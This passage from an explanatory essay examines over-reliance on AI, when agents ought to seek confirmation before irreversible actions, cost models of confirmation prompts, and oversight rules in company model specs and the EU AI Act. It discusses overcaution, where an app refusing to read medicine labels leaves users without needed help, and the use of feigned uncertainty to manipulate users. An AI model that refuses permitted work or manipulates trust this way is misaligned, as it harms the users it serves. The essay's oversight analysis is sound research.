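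*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both. A fourth group was not asked to do either.

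Ghosh and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than no questions, although the researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered those questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions (p = .002). Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although those who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

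Even an effective prompt is useful only if people will put up with it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such interruptions more than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. If so, a prompt on every answer could drive users to a rival app without one. They would be more likely to accept a prompt that appears only on medicine labels.

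### When an agent should ask first

AI agents act as well as answer, so the most direct way for them to respond to stakes is to ask before doing something the user can't undo. Sakib and colleagues recommend this for blind users, and also recommend that agents indicate at each step whether a problem came from the user's photograph or from the model. They based these proposals on six interviews and did not test them.

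An invented example shows why it matters which actions need confirmation. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Ninety of the actions are reversible, such as renaming a file, and an error in one of these does the user 1 unit of harm. The other ten are irreversible, such as sending a payment, and an error does 100 units of harm. Each request for confirmation does 0.1 units of harm by taking the user's time and attention, and for now we assume the user catches every error in the actions they are asked to confirm.

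- Confirming everything costs 100 × 0.1, or 10 units a day.
- Confirming nothing loses an average of 90 × 0.02 × 1 on the reversible actions and 10 × 0.02 × 100 on the irreversible ones, a total of 21.8.
- Confirming only the irreversible actions costs 1 unit for the requests and 1.8 for errors in the reversible actions, a total of 2.8.

Under the expected-cost rule, confirmation is worth its 0.1 units for an irreversible action, where it prevents an average loss of 2 units, but not for a reversible one, where it prevents an average loss of 0.02.

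But users don't catch every error. The second column of figures in the table shows what happens if they approve half of the errors without reading them. The third uses the rate from Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which people refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

| Average daily cost | All errors caught | Half caught | 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 10.0 | 20.9 | 28.8 |
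| Confirm nothing | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Confirm only irreversible actions | 2.8 | 12.8 | 20.1 |

If users miss half the errors, confirming every action is barely better than confirming none. At the miss rate in Anthropic's test, it is worse, because it interrupts users 100 times a day and gives them little protection. Confirming only the irreversible actions is still the best of the three options, but it no longer helps much.

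The table also assumes that people read just as carefully whether they get ten requests a day or 100. If they read all ten but only half of the 100, the cost is 2.8 with ten requests and 20.9 with 100. Asking less often would then have a second advantage, since users would pay more attention to each request.

An undo option reduces the harm from errors that users have already approved or never saw. An email program can, for instance, hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Suppose the agent in the example never asks for confirmation, but users can undo its ten irreversible actions for a while and notice half of the errors in time. Each error they notice causes a loss of 1 unit instead of 100. The average daily loss is then 11.9, slightly less than with requests that catch half the errors. Using both would reduce it to about 7.9, if users who miss an error the first time are still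 as likely as anyone else to notice it later.

An undo option would suit the students who objected when an agent emailed a professor before they could read the message. It would help a blind user less if they don't know that anything has gone wrong, unless the agent also reports what it did. Some actions, such as taking a pill, can't be undone.

An assistant can also state what it has not checked. If the woman photographs a medicine bottle, the app might report that the dose is legible but that part of the label is outside the picture. Checking would then be easier, because she would know what to photograph again or ask about. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes would not tell her which details to check, so she would have to check everything or nothing.

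When the user can't settle the question alone, the assistant can pass it to a person, as some participants in *Say It My Way* wanted for medication labels. This helps only if that person can do better than the AI. A volunteer can read out the dose on a label, but only a pharmacist or doctor should say whether the medication is safe to take with another drug. Asking takes less effort if the assistant also passes on the photograph and the conversation, as Aira does.

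### Misjudged stakes and routine warnings

This approach depends on the system recognising which actions are risky, and it will sometimes be wrong. In the example, if the agent mistakes one of the ten irreversible actions for a reversible one and does not ask about it, the daily cost rises from 2.8 to 4.7. If it mistakes ten reversible actions for irreversible ones and asks about them, the cost rises only to 3.6. So when an agent can't tell whether an action is reversible, it should usually ask.

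That advice backfires if the agent is unsure too often, because extra requests can make people stop reading them. With the numbers above, a request about an irreversible action is worth making only if users catch more than 5 per cent of the errors. In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate had fallen to about that level after 50 or more prompts. Designers therefore need to measure how many errors users catch as well as how many requests they approve. They can do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request.

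Users can supply some of the missing information. A person could tell the agent never to pay more than $50 without asking, or to treat every email to her employer as important. But people can't foresee every risk, and someone setting up a new app may not know what it can do. A sensible default would cover payments, deletions and messages to other people, and users could add their own rules.

Designers could use these techniques to manipulate people, as they could by controlling when errors occur. Kim and colleagues warn that someone spreading misinformation could add expressions of uncertainty to make it more persuasive. An app that sounded unsure about trivial details might seem honest, and people might believe its confident claims about medicines as a result. To detect this, a tester would have to compare how often the app expresses doubt with how often it is wrong, separately for trivial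 and serious questions.

Too much caution can also harm people who have nobody else to ask. An app that refuses to read medicine labels protects a user who would otherwise trust a wrong answer, but it may leave another unable to take a medicine she needs. Kim and colleagues note that reducing trust may be undesirable where people already trust a system too little. Instead of refusing, it would usually be better for the app to read out what it can, say which parts are uncertain and offer to connect the user to a person. If nobody is available, the user can at least weigh the risk of taking a wrong dose against the risk of missing one.

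### Company policies and EU law

AI companies say they want their models to take the stakes into account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers when to ask clarifying questions, how to limit side effects and how to express uncertainty. It calls for more explicit warnings of uncertainty when a wrong answer could have serious consequences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in minor details but control their effects on the real world.

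OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This could help an agent deal with risks that nobody listed in advance, but it makes it harder for users to predict when the agent will ask.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why the company wants certain behaviour, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Claude is meant to express calibrated uncertainty and to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for human approval is most likely to be worthwhile. This caution is close to the policy of asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions.

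These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. They are not evidence that the models do behave this way, or that people make better decisions when they do. A model could ask permission before every deletion, as its developer intended, and users could still approve the requests without reading them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risk. They must enable the people overseeing a system to disregard or reverse its output, to stop it, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Most of these systems originally had to comply by August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such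 as recruitment.

People can reverse a wrong output only if they notice that it is wrong, and knowing about over-reliance may not be enough to help them notice. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about automation errors did not help them notice the events the aid missed. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against requiring every system to express uncertainty, at least until there is more research, and want companies to test their wording on users before release. A company testing a recruitment system could plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many of the wrong ones recruiters reverse.
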